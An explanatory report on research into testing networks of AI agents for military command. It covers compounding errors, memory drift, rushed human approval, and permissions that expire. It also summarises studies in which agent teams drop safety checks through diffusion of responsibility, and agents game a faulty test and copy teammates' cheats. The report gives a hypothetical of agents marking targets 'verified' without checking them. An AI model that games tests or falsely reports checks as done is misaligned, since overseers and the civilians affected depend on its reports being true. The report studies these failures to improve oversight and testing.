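Testers usually sort situations into classes and test examples from each. This works if they know beforehand what the system can receive, do and connect to, but an agent makes up its actions as it goes and decides where to look for information. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships and aircraft. It decides where the picture has gaps and which radars or sonars to query, so it chooses the sources used to judge its own picture. If testers add bad weather and the picture gets worse, they cannot easily tell whether the cause was the weather or the agent's new choice of sensors.

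Sorting actions into classes can also hide the dangerous ones. In another scenario, an agent proposes two moves. One would shift a maintenance unit between support areas. The other would pull a unit away from protecting the main attacking force an hour before the attack. Both count as "unit reassignment", so a tester who samples one example from that class might see only the harmless move.

The assumption of stability fails because an agent's memories change its behavior after testing. Testers normally treat old results as valid until someone installs a new version, and new memories don't change the version number, so nothing prompts a new test. When one naval watch hands over to the next, for example, the agent passes on its own earlier guesses along with what the sensors observed, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. Both affect what the agent does next. An agent's goals can also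 shift. If an agent coordinating several headquarters changes their priorities, it may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misreading the commander's intent, and the resulting orders can look the same.

It is hard to judge a system from its parts when several agents share the work. Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent that assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different troop positions and timetables. No test of a single agent would reveal the conflict. Human staff might have noticed it while talking to each other, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

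Supervision weakens when the agent sets the pace. In the paper's example, an agent keeps proposing new tasks for units as they finish old ones or suffer losses. If it makes 600 proposals in a 12-hour shift, one officer has 72 seconds to review each, or 24 seconds if heavy fighting triples the number. The officer may approve nearly all of them because the agent is reliable, or because of automation bias. Headquarters cannot tell which from the approval rate alone, so Richard and colleagues want it to record rejections and the reasons for them.

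### Errors over fifty steps

An agent preparing a strike option might take 50 steps, such as opening files, requesting images, comparing dates and asking other agents for estimates. If each step succeeds with probability r and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is rⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% reliability, this is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605.

About four runs in ten would contain at least one error. For 95% of runs to be error-free, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

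Real steps are not independent, because the output of each becomes the input of the next. An agent that picks the wrong building at step 3 may carry out the remaining 47 steps correctly on that building. A later step may also catch the mistake, so not every run with an error ends badly. If each of the 50 steps fails 1% of the time overall, the share of runs without errors could be anywhere from 50%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if the same 1% of runs contain all the errors.

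Testers therefore have to run the whole task many times, judge both the path and the result, and count each run as one trial, so 300 runs of 50 steps give 300 trials, not 15,000. Even good runs will differ. Richard and colleagues expect that two staffs who give a planning agent the same problem may get different plans, even if neither staff made a mistake.

### Ten claims that testers might support

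Richard and colleagues doubt that current methods can support a broad claim such as "this network is safe for command". They propose ten narrower claims, which they think testers could support once the methods mature.

| Claim | Method | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suits one stated role and set of conditions | Sample scenarios from a declared operating envelope, as developers of self-driving cars do | A war with an active enemy is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
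| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Check each recorded step and use of a tool | Labelling steps is expensive, and AI judges are unreliable |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules | Block a forbidden action before the agent carries it out | Mission goals are often too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeat runs to set a baseline, then monitor the agent in use | A good average can hide unstable behaviour on particular tasks |
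| Testers can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified | Study logs, replay runs and alter items in memory | Logs show what the agent used, but not what caused the change |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on the error in time | Record which conclusions came from which facts, then repair them | Harm can occur before every copy is corrected |
| Evidence holds for the whole team of agents | Rerun scenarios with different team structures, and try to make the whole team fail | The number of combinations grows quickly |
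| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Distort messages and measure the effect | Testers learn only about distortions they try |
| Testers can follow an error from agent to agent | Plant known faults and see how far they spread | Checks at handovers can miss a false message in the correct format |
| Testers can detect new behaviour that arises in the group | Monitor consistency, tool use and coordination | Nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm |

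The claim about fixed rules is probably the most useful at present. For example, software could block any strike option that relies on an expired target record. But this form of run-time assurance checks only that someone made an entry, so it would pass a record that an analyst had renewed without reviewing it.

Checking an agent's steps is slow, so developers often ask another language model to judge them. Richard and colleagues cite evidence against relying on such judges. In the first benchmark to compare their verdicts with expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the scoring instructions changed the verdicts even when the meaning stayed the same. In another experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to flag runs for closer review, but not to certify a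 system.

The claim about corrections would have mattered in a case like Minab. One agent might learn that a "naval facility" is now a school and correct its own memory after other agents have copied the old label into a target summary, a ranked list and a strike plan. To correct every copy, the software must have recorded the source of each agent's information when the agent first stored it. Richard and colleagues think few systems in service keep such records.

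Tests of whole teams of agents need many runs because results vary so much from one run to the next. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester who compared two designs over a few exercises could easily pick the worse one. Richard and colleagues also suggest buying models from more than one supplier, since agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

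### Why permission should expire

An agent with a memory changes through use, so the evidence about it goes out of date, as an unchecked target record does. Richard and colleagues therefore treat permission to field the agent as a continuing decision. Approval should state the conditions under which it expires and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

An approval could expire on a fixed date, or earlier if someone adds a model, a tool or another agent, or if the system's behaviour moves outside the tested range. To detect gradual change, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it some of the same inputs as the working system, and compare the answers. But some differences will be improvements, and a person still has to decide which ones.

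Military engineers can build new tools quickly in wartime. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) summarises a DefenseScoop interview with an official of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Engineers there built about 33 apps inside Maven in the first two weeks of the Iran war. One app summarised diplomatic cables, and another condensed a day of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds. About half of the 33 are still in use.

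If every addition had cancelled Maven's approval, officials would have needed to renew it more than twice a day, and they would soon have done so without reading the renewals. American medical regulators have a more practical method, which Richard and colleagues mention as a possible model. They let a manufacturer get approval in advance for a limited range of changes. The Pentagon could do the same for cable summaries and require a full review of any tool that affects a target list. But it would have to track where the information goes, because some of Transportation Command's data also appear on the dashboard of the commander running the war, so a logistics error could reach someone who makes decisions about strikes.

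Army Cyber Command staff check their AI agents' work daily and gradually decide what the agents may do alone, its commander, Christopher Eubank, said in October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, a human remains in the loop for all of the agents' work. Eubank described giving the agents more freedom as they improve, but did not mention a date when that freedom would expire. An expiry date would help because staff would have to justify renewing an agent's autonomy even if nobody had noticed a problem.

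### Gaps in the study

Richard and colleagues inferred from the properties of agents, without running experiments, that the usual methods would work poorly. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has validated those remedies in military command. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Their findings are a good guide to what a test plan for Agent Network should address, but they cannot show that the Pentagon's unpublished plan fails to address it.

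The largest gap is in supervision, because none of the ten claims covers whether officers can understand an agent, notice its mistakes and stop it in time. Richard and colleagues left this out because it requires experiments with people, and because testers must know how the agent normally behaves before they can judge whether officers trust it too much. But the Pentagon's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders stay in charge. Until someone measures how often officers catch the agents' errors, that assurance rests mostly on an officer being present.

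### How teams of agents behave in experiments

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) provides some of the missing evidence about teams. The researchers asked Anthropic models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to sacrifice to save money.

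Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. That is 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 test patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A model's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a team on another.

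Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification. This mostly restored the single agent's level of safety, although one model's team remained 8 points short on the news task.

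Agents can also copy cheating from their teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking their instructions. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

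An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheat and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds later, 30% of the agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents had posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. No agent in the large networks cheated on a second problem.

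A command network could have similar faults. The agent that plans a strike might assume another agent has checked for civilians, when that agent checks only the coordinates it receives. Or one agent might mark a target "verified" without looking for a recent image, because the form requires an entry. If the software accepts the form, other agents that read it may start doing the same. Officers would then see every check marked as complete, although no agent had done them.

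The two studies do not show how often this would happen in a headquarters. Both used civilian tasks, with no enemy and no officers reviewing each result. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic models and deliberately gave them conflicting goals. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are good reason to test a whole network, but the percentages should not be used as forecasts for Agent Network.

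In a direct test, testers would give the same simulated target list to one agent and to the full network, with the same officers reviewing the options. The list would include buildings that have been converted into schools, and the shared record would contain a few forms marked "verified" with no recent image. Testers would count how many schools each arrangement approved as targets and how many agents copied the shortcut of marking forms "verified" without a recent image. They would then repeat the exercise with one agent or officer responsible for the final safety check. To limit the effect of evaluation awareness, they should run the test in the software that staff use every day.
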